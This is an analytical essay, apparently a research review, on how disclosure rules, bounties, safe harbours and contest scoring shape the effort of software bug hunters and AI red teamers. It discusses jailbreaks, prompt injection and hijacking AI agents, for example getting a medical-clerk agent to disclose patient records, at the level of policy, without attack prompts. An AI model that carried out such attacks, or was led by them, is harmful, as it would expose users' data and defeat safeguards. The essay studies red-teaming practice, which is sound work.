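A disclosure rule can also put pressure on the firm that has to fix the flaw. Project Zero is a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, much of it made by other companies. Google's researchers had previously let vendors decide when to publish. Under that arrangement, many fixes took over six months and some flaws were never fixed (Google Project Zero, 2019; page since updated).

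Project Zero gives vendors 90 days to fix a bug, then publishes the technical details even if there is no fix. In February 2015, it added a 14-day grace period for vendors whose fix was nearly ready. Security Magazine reported that from January 2020 Project Zero kept details private for the full 90 days by default, even if the vendor fixed the bug sooner. Since 2021, it has waited 30 days after a fix made within the deadline before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix first.

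In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced that Project Zero was trialing a further rule. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero now publishes the vendor, the product and the deadline's expiry date, but still keeps the technical details private. The rule aims to alert companies that build products from other firms' components, because they often take a long time to pass on a fix.

There is good reason to think that vendors respond to deadlines. As of July 2025, 95.5% of the flaws that Project Zero had reported with a 90-day deadline were fixed before the team published them. Of the 1,927 reported since the grace period began, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period. Repairs have also become quicker. SoS-VO's *Vulnerabilities Found by Google Researchers in 2021 Got Patched* gives an average repair time of 67 days in 2019, 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021.

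Part of this improvement may come from changes in what the team chose to examine, which Schoen (2022), a member of Project Zero, warned could shift the figures as much as changes in vendors' behaviour. The team also acknowledges that some vendors have prioritised its reports over those without a deadline, so flaws reported by other people may have been fixed later.

The effect of the 2025 change is harder to judge. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* lists reports from June to December of that year, and vendors resolved about two-thirds of them within 90 days. Project Zero's 2026 list, *Reporting Transparency*, includes 46 reports whose 90 days had run out by 3 November, and vendors resolved 37 of them (80%) in time. Both groups of reports fell under the new rule, so the difference doesn't measure its effect. "Resolved" also includes cases the vendor decided not to fix. The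 trial's main purpose was to get fixes to users sooner, but the 2026 list gives a date for the first protected device in only 11 of 57 resolved cases.

These records tell us little about how much effort people put into finding the flaws. Project Zero listed about six reports a month in the second half of 2025 and about 11 a month in 2026. More than half of the 2026 reports came after 5 August. The lists don't include the hours worked or the number of people searching, and AI tools for finding flaws were improving at the same time. The team's members also receive a salary and could expect to publish under either version of the rule.

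A deadline might matter more to an independent bug hunter who wants public credit and could otherwise wait indefinitely for a vendor's permission. Project Zero also believes prompt publication excites other researchers and leads to follow-up work, though it doesn't measure this. The early notice could in principle attract rivals, who learn from it that someone has found a flaw in a particular product. Willis doubts the notice helps attackers, because people already assume that any moderately complex system has flaws.

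### Invitation-only and public programmes

Private programmes, which admit only people the firm invites, are largely missing from these records. Laszka and colleagues had no data on them, and *Given Enough Eyeballs* notes that HackerOne doesn't disclose how many exist. Wachs collected 124,172 publicly listed reports, but HackerOne had estimated that only about 20% of the reports it managed were publicly listed. Firms had disclosed the contents of only 9% of the listed reports.

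Private programmes probably lose some effort by having fewer participants. In the 35 public programmes, the number of bugs found rose with the number of bug hunters to the power of 1.10. At that rate, 20 participants would find 83% fewer bugs than 100. But a firm that chooses its 20 participants well could lose much less. Walshe and Simpson found that HackerOne's top 100 users had submitted more than half of all its reports.

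A ban on publication may also put off bug hunters who use their reports as credentials. In Wachs's data, 59% of people with at least ten credited reports linked their HackerOne profile to an outside page, such as LinkedIn or GitHub, compared with 79% of those with at least ten disclosed reports. But people who want a job in security may also work harder to get their reports disclosed. A private programme that forbids publication would have to offer something else, such as higher pay or less competition.

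Walshe and Simpson explain that people work without pay in public bug bounty programmes partly to build the reputation they need to get into private ones. A private programme may therefore increase the effort people put into other firms' public programmes, even if its own participants never publish anything.

Many firms also begin with a private programme and open it to everyone later. HackerOne's co-founder Alex Rice told CSO that this had worked well for building relationships with a small number of hackers. The invited hackers may find most of the easy flaws before the programme opens to the public, which would leave fewer for later participants to find.

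### Popular firms, easy targets and good rules

Programmes with a disclosure clause fixed 102 bugs a year and those without one fixed 36. This gap could exist even if the clause had no effect, because firms with enough staff to write careful rules may also be well known or have large, complicated websites. A well-known name attracts bug hunters because it looks good on a CV, and a large, complicated website has more flaws to find.

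Both Laszka and colleagues and *Given Enough Eyeballs* adjust for the traffic to a firm's website. Laszka and colleagues use traffic as a rough measure of the site's complexity, while *Given Enough Eyeballs* uses it as a measure of popularity. Traffic can't measure both accurately, because a simple site may have many visitors, and a specialist firm with few visitors may run software full of flaws. Adjusting for it therefore leaves some differences between firms in both complexity and popularity.

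A programme's age creates a similar problem. Wachs found that firms were about two percentage points more likely to disclose a report if it was among the first tenth they received, possibly to show bug hunters that they were good to work with. The easiest flaws are also still unfound at that stage. Disclosure would therefore correlate with more discoveries even if no bug hunter chose a programme for its disclosure rule.

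The number of bugs found is also an imperfect measure of what a firm gains because, as Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) point out, it ignores how likely anyone else was to discover them. A rule that attracts many people to obvious problems could look better than one that leads a few specialists to the flaws attackers would use.

Comparing a programme before and after a change in its disclosure clause, while its pay and product stayed the same, would remove the differences between firms. Laszka and colleagues had the rule histories of 77 programmes but used them to find periods when the rules were stable, not to compare results before and after a change.

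## What red teamers say they want and what AI companies allow

Bug bounty records show which programmes people chose but not why. Researchers have asked bug hunters and AI red teamers for their reasons, and the answers help explain why a ban on publication might drive one person away and make no difference to another. But these answers don't measure effort, and none of the researchers compared the hours people worked under different rules.

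### How bug hunters rank money, learning and reputation

The best figures come from software security. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, first asked 56 bug hunters to list everything that influenced their decisions about bounties. They condensed the answers into 54 factors, asked 159 people to rate each one, and interviewed 24 people who had taken part in the surveys. From the ratings they estimated a worth for each factor, such that

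chance that a bug hunter prefers A to B = worth of A ÷ (worth of A + worth of B)

The last column below applies this formula to money and each of the other benefits of bug hunting.

| Benefit | Worth | Chance of preferring money |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.191 | – |
| Learning | 0.170 | 53% |
| Enjoyment | 0.140 | 58% |
| Legal safe harbour | 0.118 | 62% |
| Flexible work | 0.095 | 67% |
| Career opportunities | 0.091 | 68% |
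| Community | 0.071 | 73% |
| Helping others | 0.062 | 75% |
| Reputation | 0.048 | 80% |
| Merchandise and other non-cash rewards | 0.013 | 94% |

Reputation's low ranking surprised Akgul and colleagues, because earlier researchers had suggested that it might matter as much as money. A ban on publication may still matter, because a published report can help its author find work, and career opportunities had nearly twice the worth of reputation. Published reports also teach other people, and 18 of the 24 interviewees mentioned learning from them.

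When bug hunters choose between programmes, they care most about scope, meaning the products and types of flaw a programme covers. Whether a programme allows publication came 12th out of 15 factors. Yet they rated access to other people's published reports third among 13 features of bounty platforms. A bug hunter who works for a company that forbids publication can still learn from the reports other companies release, so a single company may lose little by forbidding it. If most companies did the same, everyone would have fewer reports to learn from.

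Slow or missing replies were the worst problem, followed by disappointing decisions, such as a lower severity rating than the bug hunter expected. Limits on publication ranked 14th out of 16 problems. A company that handles reports poorly can miss findings even after someone has done the searching. Two interviewees said they might not report a possible flaw if they expected an argument about scope.

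Most of the 159 respondents probably came from a group of 586 people contacted because they had a public report on HackerOne or Bugcrowd from the first half of 2020. Another publication may have mattered less to them than a first one would to a newcomer. The survey also did not include people who wanted to take part in bounties but couldn't.

People who rate money highly won't necessarily work many more hours if they are paid more. On HackerOne and at Google, the total number of findings rose much less than bounties did. Just over half of the people in the survey spent under ten hours a week on bounties. Someone who searches after work may care a lot about the reward but have no more free time to spend on it.

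### What AI red teamers say

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) is based on interviews with 28 people who attacked language models. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, when companies had hardly any formal red teams for such models. Most interviewees worked in their own time, out of curiosity, for fun, or because they worried about harm. Some had a professional interest, and many mentioned the social credit they got for a good post. One said they wanted to be hired to do it.

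Apart from the professionals, most red teamers estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack, and occasionally up to a day if they planned to write an article or blog post about it. This is a rare hint of how publication affects the time AI red teamers invest, and it suggests that a ban on publishing could lead them to spend less time on attacks. But people probably choose to write about their most interesting attacks, which might have taken longer anyway.

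Inie and colleagues began with the people who posted most about jailbreaks, so their sample over-represents people who enjoy publicity. These people also relied on each other's posts, borrowing and adapting ideas from Twitter, Reddit and group chats. Even members of professional red teams used Twitter to build up their methods. A confidentiality agreement could therefore make other red teamers less productive, as well as reducing the effort of the person who signs it.

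For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who design or evaluate the prompt collections used in red teaming. Some wanted to study jailbreaks already in use, while others wanted to fill technical or regulatory gaps. Their disciplines also influenced whether they treated red teaming as open-ended exploration or as a classification task. A red teamer's training may therefore affect where they look for flaws, whatever the reward.

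### Employers who want fewer findings

Some employers discourage red teamers from trying too hard. *Organization Matters* includes the account of a contracted red teamer in China whose boss hinted, on the fifth day of a test, that the defending team should win to avoid trouble later. Another contractor's team found it could interrupt the core functions of weather prediction software. Managers were at first pleased with some of the results and considered promoting them on social media, but later ordered the team to stop.

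Much of this pressure came from timing. Red teaming often began only after developers had built the product, and sometimes just before its release, so a serious finding threatened the launch. Junior staff also found the pressure hard to resist. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

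Employers can limit what red teamers look for without asking them to put in less effort. One participant's team at a social media company tested only for words on an assigned list. A product's owner could still count this as red teaming.

The study covers 17 people in one country, so it can't show how common such pressure is. It does show that a fixed salary doesn't guarantee full effort, because the employer still decides whether a finding is welcome. A tester who holds back after a hint from the boss can still record the same number of hours.

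### Credit, anonymity and identity checks

The same person may want public credit for a finding and anonymity while searching for it. Credit for a single finding matters more to people who are starting out than to established bug hunters. Nine of the bug hunters whom Akgul and colleagues interviewed said that companies don't take people without a reputation seriously, and a reputation normally comes from reporting valid flaws. Five said their reputation brought them invitations to private programmes.

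Anonymity matters to people who fear the company they are testing. An independent red teamer who breaks the terms of service could lose their account or face a lawsuit. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, AI researcher Shayne Longpre said people may also worry about their chances of a job at the company. If so, the people who most want an AI career have the most to gain from publishing a finding under their own name, but also the most to lose if the company dislikes it.

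Employees have less freedom to speak publicly. According to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), they may be unable to raise concerns in public without breaking a confidentiality agreement or their company's norms. Anonymous publication wouldn't protect them much if only a few colleagues knew about the finding.

AI companies that pay for jailbreaks usually want to know who is taking part. OpenAI's bounty for biological jailbreaks accepts only applicants with experience in AI red teaming, security or biosecurity. Companies have good reason to be careful, because a successful participant may obtain dangerous information. Even critics of the companies' secrecy accept some checks. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) propose an independent organisation that would receive jailbreak reports and verify the identity of everyone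 who submits one.

Identity checks exclude people who insist on anonymity, and experience requirements exclude talented people without a track record. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests letting newcomers prove themselves in a test environment that contains no sensitive information. None of these sources measures how many people identity checks turn away. A company could partly measure this by counting applicants who quit when asked for identification, but the count would miss people who never apply.

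### What 264 AI companies accept

A red teamer also has to find a company that wants the report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. They sorted the companies into three groups:

- 46 companies (17%) tell people how to report AI flaws, though some offer no reward.
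- 115 companies (44%) accept reports of security flaws but have no policy on AI flaws.
- 103 companies (39%) either have no public way to report a flaw or refuse reports about AI.

Few companies refuse AI reports outright. Of the 103 companies in the last group, 96 have no reporting channel for any kind of flaw, and only seven exclude AI reports. One of the seven, the Brazilian bank Nubank, called its exclusion temporary. Companies whose policies don't mention AI flaws may still accept reports of them. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, for example, has fixed some. But a red teamer who can't tell whether a flaw is eligible has less reason to spend a week looking for it.

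The 48 companies that mention AI flaws accept some types much more often than others. The table shows how often their policies include or exclude some of the main types.

| Type of flaw | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model or its secrets) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (text that hijacks a model's instructions) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
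| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 |

Companies readily accept reports of flaws that resemble ordinary security failures, such as a leak of personal data, but they are less willing to pay for reports of bad answers. Eight companies justified an exclusion by saying the problem had no demonstrable impact on security, seven called it expected behaviour, and five said reports of it were hard to reproduce.

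Piao and colleagues compared company policies with 320 incidents from a public database and 260 academic papers to see whether the policies matched real problems. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the 264 companies accepted reports of them. Academic security research also concentrated on technical attacks. Bounties may therefore draw effort away from the failures that most often reach the news. But the database relies on media reports and public submissions, so it probably misses many technical flaws that companies fixed quietly.

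Lower pay doesn't seem to be the main obstacle once a company accepts reports of AI flaws. Of 33 bounty programmes that published their rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws of equal severity, nine generally paid more and four paid less. The highest reward for an AI flaw never exceeded the highest for a conventional one.

### OpenAI's safety bounty

When Piao and colleagues collected their data, which run to August 2025, OpenAI took reports of AI problems through a separate channel without rewards. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a public bounty for safety problems that don't qualify as security flaws. It covers three areas:

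- AI agents that take harmful actions, including agents that an attacker has hijacked.
- Leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information.
- Ways round its controls on accounts, such as bans.

Jailbreaks are outside the scope, but OpenAI occasionally runs private bounties for some of them, including those involving biological risks, and researchers must apply to take part. It may also reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a clear fix.

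An attack that hijacks an agent must work at least 50% of the time to qualify for a reward from OpenAI. The rule spares OpenAI from investigating flukes, but it also excludes some dangerous attacks. An attack that works 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. A red teamer who finds one must spend more time making it reliable or forgo the reward. Some will give up, and OpenAI won't hear about a flaw that an attacker could exploit by trying repeatedly.

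*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* reports that OpenAI's bug bounty programme rewarded only six flaws between July 2025 and the public launch. The average payout over the latest three months was $250, the minimum. The most likely explanation, according to the post, is that OpenAI's systems are mostly robust, but it also suggests that too few people know about the programme or that OpenAI judges reports too strictly. The six rewards don't show which explanation is right without a record of how many people searched for flaws and for how long.

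### Google's objection to jailbreak bounties

Google doesn't pay for jailbreaks, though it pays for many other AI flaws, with a top reward of $20,000 according to the same post. Piao and colleagues quote Google's published explanation that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that "fully mitigating" the problem "may be completely infeasible".

The first reason is strong for rude or offensive answers, since the person who sees them asked for them, but weak for instructions that could help someone hurt others. The second reason depends on what the bounty is for. Paying for more examples of a problem the company can't fix may achieve little, but a company that wants to estimate how strong its safeguards are could still learn from how quickly people get past them.

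Google asks users to report bad answers through buttons in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found that they could report a particular answer but had no way to describe a jailbreak method. Few people would spend weeks searching for a universal jailbreak if they could only report it this way, so if Google received no such reports, it would learn very little about whether universal jailbreaks exist.

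### Questions that the UK agencies left open

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its AI Security Institute have cautiously supported public programmes for finding ways past AI safeguards. Their joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*, considers how far cybersecurity methods can help. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the agencies advise companies to define the scope clearly, make reports easy to reproduce, and deal with known weaknesses before inviting outsiders.

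If a company follows the last piece of advice, outsiders have fewer easy flaws to find, as happens when a programme runs privately before opening to the public. The agencies also warn that checking reports can take a lot of work and that a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer.

They left several questions to further research, including what incentives participants need, how open programmes should be, and how to judge the severity of a bypass without knowing where someone will use the model. The same jailbreak could be trivial in a chatbot that recommends films and serious in an agent with access to a laboratory, so red teamers may not be able to predict how much they will be paid for finding it.

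### The case for a safe harbour

Many red teamers work outside any bounty programme, often against companies' terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that these terms, and how companies enforce them, discourage honest testing. It proposes that the major AI developers promise a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect them from losing their accounts.

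The technical protection matters because a promise not to sue is of little use to someone who has lost access to the model. Companies had already suspended some researchers' accounts, and the journalist Lucas Mearian reported the researchers' complaint that people could not appeal. A suspension immediately ends a researcher's search for flaws, and news of it may discourage others who have received no warning.

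Some companies let selected researchers test their models. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* calls these schemes an inadequate substitute for independent access, because they represent too few communities, lack funding and depend on the companies' incentives. A company that chooses who tests its models also influences which failures the testers are likely to notice.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. Mearian reported that OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". OpenAI's response shows that a company can change such terms quickly, but it doesn't show whether more people then tested its models.

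The survey of bug hunters gives some reason to expect that they would. Only four of the first 56 people mentioned safe harbour when listing the benefits of bounties, but the later group of 159 rated it fourth out of ten. Of the 24 interviewees, 16 thought that bounties without safe harbour were risky, and six wouldn't consider joining one. Bug hunters may take the protection for granted until they come across a programme that lacks it.

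The main objection, which economists have also raised about software, is that attackers could claim the same protection. The objection is probably stronger for jailbreaks, because someone who wants dangerous instructions has them as soon as the model answers. Longpre and colleagues would protect only good-faith research and believe that this need not increase misuse. A company might still struggle to recognise good faith from a list of prompts unless researchers identify themselves first, which would bring back the problem of anonymity.

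Many AI companies now have some kind of safe harbour. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mention AI flaws and 18% of the others. But a safe harbour typically covers only people who follow the programme's rules, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that it may not clearly apply to jailbreaks if the programme excludes them. A red teamer could therefore be protected while looking for a data leak but not while looking for a universal jailbreak of the same model.

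### How long findings should stay secret

Companies have a serious reason for secrecy, since anyone can use a powerful jailbreak that a red teamer publishes before the company has blocked it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that such a jailbreak isn't safe to post on social media, but they object to secrecy agreements that continue after the fix, like those in OpenAI's and Anthropic's biological bounties.

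Under the proposed rules, companies could keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret, but red teamers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed deadline. Red teamers could also inform governments and other affected companies. Under present agreements, someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may not know whether they can tell more than one of those companies.

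Much of this disagreement depends on whether companies can fix jailbreaks. A publication deadline works in ordinary software because the vendor can usually repair the flaw in time. If a jailbreak has no lasting fix, researchers working to a deadline might eventually publish an attack that still works. OpenAI has argued that problems with models "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", and Google says that fixing them takes long-term effort. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a company block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Google's Project Zero can defend its 90-day deadline with years of figures on repair times. AI companies could help settle the argument by publishing how long they take to block a jailbreak and how often the same jailbreak later works again.

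A general description of a jailbreak is less dangerous than a full set of prompts. Publishing one could give the red teamer credit and still leave an attacker with most of the work, although a sufficiently novel idea might help attackers even without the details. The risk probably depends on the jailbreak, so one rule for every finding is likely to be too strict for some and too lax for others.

Companies may also have less respectable reasons for secrecy. A successful jailbreak embarrasses a company that advertises strong safeguards. Legal scholars have warned that a written record of a risk could later help someone prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of liability may explain why some reports go unanswered. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the developer of Grok, about a universal jailbreak and received only an automated reply. An overworked safety team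 could explain the silence equally well. Both authors have a stake in better reporting, since Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for their developers.

It is uncertain how much secrecy reduces the effort red teamers invest. When OpenAI announced a biological bounty for GPT-5.5, most reactions on the forum Hacker News were critical. One person interested in the work wrote that "signing an NDA [non-disclosure agreement] in this area is a lot to ask". The people who complain online may not be the ones who would have found anything, though. Bug hunters ranked limits on publication low among their problems, but they could choose from thousands of programmes, whereas someone who wants to be paid for jailbreaking a leading AI model has few alternatives.

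Anthropic offers different terms for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anyone can report one for Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Comparing this programme with Anthropic's paid, confidential bounty for biological jailbreaks wouldn't isolate the effect of secrecy, because the two also differ in pay, entry rules and required expertise. Anthropic could learn more by offering only some participants in the same bounty the right to publish.

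### Reporting to several companies at once

A jailbreak that works on several models takes more work to report, because each company may have different forms, rules and definitions of severity. It also isn't always clear which company to tell, since many applications run on another company's model. Piao and colleagues recommend that the makers of these applications either forward relevant reports or tell people which model they use.

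The CERT Coordination Center, part of the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has been the central body for receiving reports of software security flaws and coordinating fixes between vendors since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the same process. The tool is at an early stage and depends on AI companies choosing to take part.

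Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a dedicated AI organisation to grade each jailbreak against a common standard, notify every affected company, and pay the finder from a shared fund. After an embargo, it would help the finder publish under their own name. The finder would no longer have to apply to each company separately, and a method that worked on many models could earn a reward that reflected all of them. This might encourage people to look for general methods instead of tricks that work on one product. Companies would have to give up some control over severity ratings and publicity, which they have little reason to do if secrecy currently protects their reputations.

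### What outside evaluators may publish

An outside evaluator under contract needs the developer's cooperation rather than a bounty. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* notes that outsiders must negotiate access to models and depend on companies' goodwill for their findings to have any effect. An evaluator that publishes an embarrassing result may worry about losing access to the next model.

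Even an established evaluator like FAR.AI has little control over how developers respond to its findings. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, developers listen to the findings but dispute their severity, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. FAR.AI has a public leaderboard, so testing for developers doesn't stop it from publishing altogether, but the leaderboard doesn't show what it may publish about confidential tests before a model's release.

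Publication rights can distort the public record even if they don't affect effort. Suppose ten evaluators each spend 100 hours on a model, and five find a universal jailbreak. If the developer allows only the other five to publish, readers will see 500 hours of testing and no universal jailbreak, even if every published report is accurate. A developer could prevent this by agreeing before the tests begin that every evaluator may publish its hours and overall result, leaving out only the details that would help an attacker.

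## Scoring rules in AI attack competitions

Attack competitions are easier to study than bounties or confidential contracts, because organisers often publish the rules beforehand and the results afterwards, so anyone can compare what a contest paid for with what participants did. Many of the published figures come from Gray Swan, an AI security company that runs contests with money from AI developers and government institutes. The figures below are from Gray Swan's account of its first championship, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), Dziemian, Lin and colleagues' *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) and a blog post by Willison (2026).

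| Contest | Prize money | Participants | Attempts | Attempts per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's first championship, autumn 2024 | $40,000 | 631 | 100,000 | 158 |
| Agent Red Teaming Challenge, spring 2025 | $171,800 | Almost 2,000 | 1,800,000 | About 900 |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, late 2025 | $40,000 | 464 | 271,588 | 585 |
| Hack My Claw, 2026 | Not given | About 2,000 | 6,000 | 3 |

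The spring 2025 contest offered about four times as much money as the 2024 championship and drew 18 times as many attempts. Money can't explain the whole increase, because the 2025 contest also added new targets every week and allowed whole conversations, while in 2024 each attack had to work in a single message.

In Hack My Claw, Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his AI assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. The contest attracted as many people as the largest Gray Swan contest. Nobody succeeded, but the average person tried only three times. Google suspended an account because so many emails arrived.

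Prizes have since grown. CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026) announced a contest with a $100,000 prize pool that ran for most of September 2026. In October, Gray Swan's *Latest News* described the $300,000 pool for its relaunched contest as the largest yet.

### What the Agent Red Teaming Challenge paid for

Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* explains how the organisers divided the prize money in a contest that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Players tried to make AI agents (models that can use tools) break the rules of their assigned jobs, for example by getting an agent working as a medical clerk to disclose another patient's records. The organisers released 44 such target behaviours and 22 models across four waves, and called a successful attack a "break".

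| Prize money | What it rewarded |
|---|---|
| $86,000 | The most breaks, in each of the first three waves and overall |
| $45,000 | Every break, with an equal share of a fixed pool |
| $25,800 | $300 for the first person to break a model on every behaviour in a wave |
| $10,000 | $500 each for the 20 people who found the most harmless requests that models refused |
| $5,000 | $100 each for the first 50 newcomers to succeed |

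Half the money depended on the number of breaks, and players could score only once for each behaviour on each model, so finding a second way to produce the same break earned nothing. Players with a working attack therefore did better to try it on another model than to look for a different method. This rule helps organisers compare models, but it produces a poor count of separate weaknesses. There were at most 968 combinations of model and behaviour. If the published total of about 62,000 breaks follows the scoring rule, an average of at least 64 players scored on each combination.

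A break also earned the same point on a weak model as on a strong one. In Gray Swan (2025), players needed an average of 15 chats per break on Llama 3.3 70B, the least robust model, and 68 on the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most robust. The three most robust models still received more chats, between 98,000 and 119,000 each, compared with between 57,000 and 76,000 for each of the three least robust. Since each combination counted only once, anyone who wanted a high score eventually had to work on the hard ones.

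The same rule affects how to read the attack success rates, which ranged from 1.47% to 6.49% of chats. Players had no reason to break a model again on the same behaviour, so the rate mostly reflects how many tries they needed for a first success. If the contest had paid for every repetition, the rates would probably have been much higher for the same models.

The success rate also depends on the denominator. Across all 22 models, 3.5% of chats led to a break, but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives an average success rate of 12.7% for the same contest, described as a share of user sessions. The denominator made a large difference in the late 2025 contest, where players could see the response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Successes made up 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions.

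The $45,000 pool paid for every break, but each break was worth less as players found more of them. In Gray Swan's example, 3,000 breaks sharing a $15,000 pool would earn $5 each. Only the first 15,000 breaks counted, so if that limit applied to each of the three pools, a break could never be worth less than $1. Players received nothing until their winnings totaled at least $100, though smaller sums carried over to later contests. A casual player with thirty breaks at $1 each would therefore have received no money right away, but would have had a reason to enter again. Gray Swan paid 161 people, about 8% of those who took part.

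On each model, a $300 bounty went only to the first player to complete the whole set of behaviours. Someone who quickly broke eight of the nine had a strong reason to concentrate on the last, usually the hardest. After a rival had completed the set, breaking the ninth behaviour earned only an ordinary point and a share of the pool.

The top five players tied at 924 breaks, and the organisers ranked them by speed. Since 924 is exactly 21 times 44, all five had probably succeeded at everything that counted. Their results show how fast they were but not how much more they could have found, and the main leaderboard gave them no reason to continue. The fourth-place player won the most money overall, $9,262, presumably by collecting more of the bounties and weekly prizes.

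As part of the reward, the ten highest scorers could get a fast-tracked interview at Gray Swan or the UK AI Security Institute. By June 2025, Gray Swan had hired more than ten contractors from among its contestants, according to its announcement of a weekly series of challenges for people who want a career in red teaming (Gray Swan, 2025). Public rankings give contestants some of the credit that bug hunters get from publishing a finding, without revealing the attack.

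### Hidden names

Players saw every model under a false name and could be disqualified for trying to identify one. This makes it harder to seek fame by beating a particular company's model, or to start with attacks already known to work on that company's products. Effort should therefore spread more evenly between models. In the late 2025 contest, Gray Swan also gave each player a different set of false names, listed alphabetically, so that a random model came first. Most models in that contest each attracted between 130 and 160 people.

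Models attacked by equal numbers of people can still receive unequal effort. Dziemian and colleagues report 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest attack success rate at 8.5%, and 12,000 on Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest at 0.5%. In the spring 2025 contest, by contrast, the robust models drew more attempts. One possible reason is that players in that contest could break every model on every behaviour if they persisted. In the later contest's main waves, nobody broke Opus 4.5 on 24 of the 37 behaviours, and people may have concluded that more attempts weren't worthwhile. Dziemian and colleagues still think the ranking of models reflects real differences, because it stayed largely stable throughout the contest.

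Models can also stay anonymous after a contest ends. Gray Swan has withheld the names of seven of the 22 models from the spring 2025 contest at the request of the AI companies. The attack success rates for these seven, between 2.99% and 4.64%, are public, but outsiders can't match them to products.

### Why o3's late entry matters

OpenAI's o3 joined the spring 2025 contest near the end. Players broke it in 349 of 13,958 chats, a rate of 2.50%, which placed it sixth out of 22 for robustness. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* notes that the late introduction may have inflated this rate.

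A model entered at the start of a competition faces all the early ideas that fail as well as the later ones that succeed. By the last week, players have dropped the bad ideas and have attacks that worked on other models. Suppose that an untested idea works 1% of the time and a proven attack works 10% of the time. If players try 900 untested ideas and 100 proven attacks on an early entrant, they would break it 19 times in 1,000 attempts. A late entrant with identical safeguards might face 500 of each, and players would break it 55 times, nearly three times as often.

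How much this matters depends on how well attacks carry over from one model to another. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in the late 2025 contest, including on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not taken part. On Gemini 3 Pro, 16% of them worked, nearly twice the highest success rate for any model in the contest, yet it was far from the weakest model. The same attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, although some of them had first succeeded there. Comparing Gemini 3 Pro's 16% with the other models' contest rates would have made a fairly robust model look like the worst.

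The mix of participants also changes, since those still playing in the fourth week are probably more persistent and skilled than the average entrant. A new model gives them new points to earn and a $300 bounty to race for. They are likely to try their best attacks on it first.

Entering late can also make a model look safer if people count breaks or types of failure instead of using the success rate. Players had little time to study o3 or find weaknesses specific to it, and its 349 breaks were the fewest of any model. A fairer test would compare how the same players did on o3 and on the other models, using only the behaviours released in the final wave, which were new for every model. Even then, players would know the older models better.

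### Difficulty and dropping out

In September 2025, HackerOne and the security training company Hack The Box ran a ten-day capture-the-flag contest with 11 AI challenges. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 504 people or teams registered and 217 were active. About 98% of those active solved the introductory challenge, and 34% solved the last one.

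The 98% is less impressive than it sounds because it covers only "active" participants, those who solved at least one challenge, and so leaves out anyone who tried the first challenge, failed and left. Of everyone who registered, 42% solved it. The other 291 may include people who never started and people who tried hard without success.

For the last challenge, the contest's logs help to separate those who found it too difficult from those who had already stopped.

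| | Solved 10 or more challenges | Solved fewer than 10 | All active players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 124 | 93 | 217 |
| Opened the last challenge | 124 | 46 | 170 |
| Solved it | 73 | 1 | 74 |
| Share of those who opened it | 59% | 2% | 44% |

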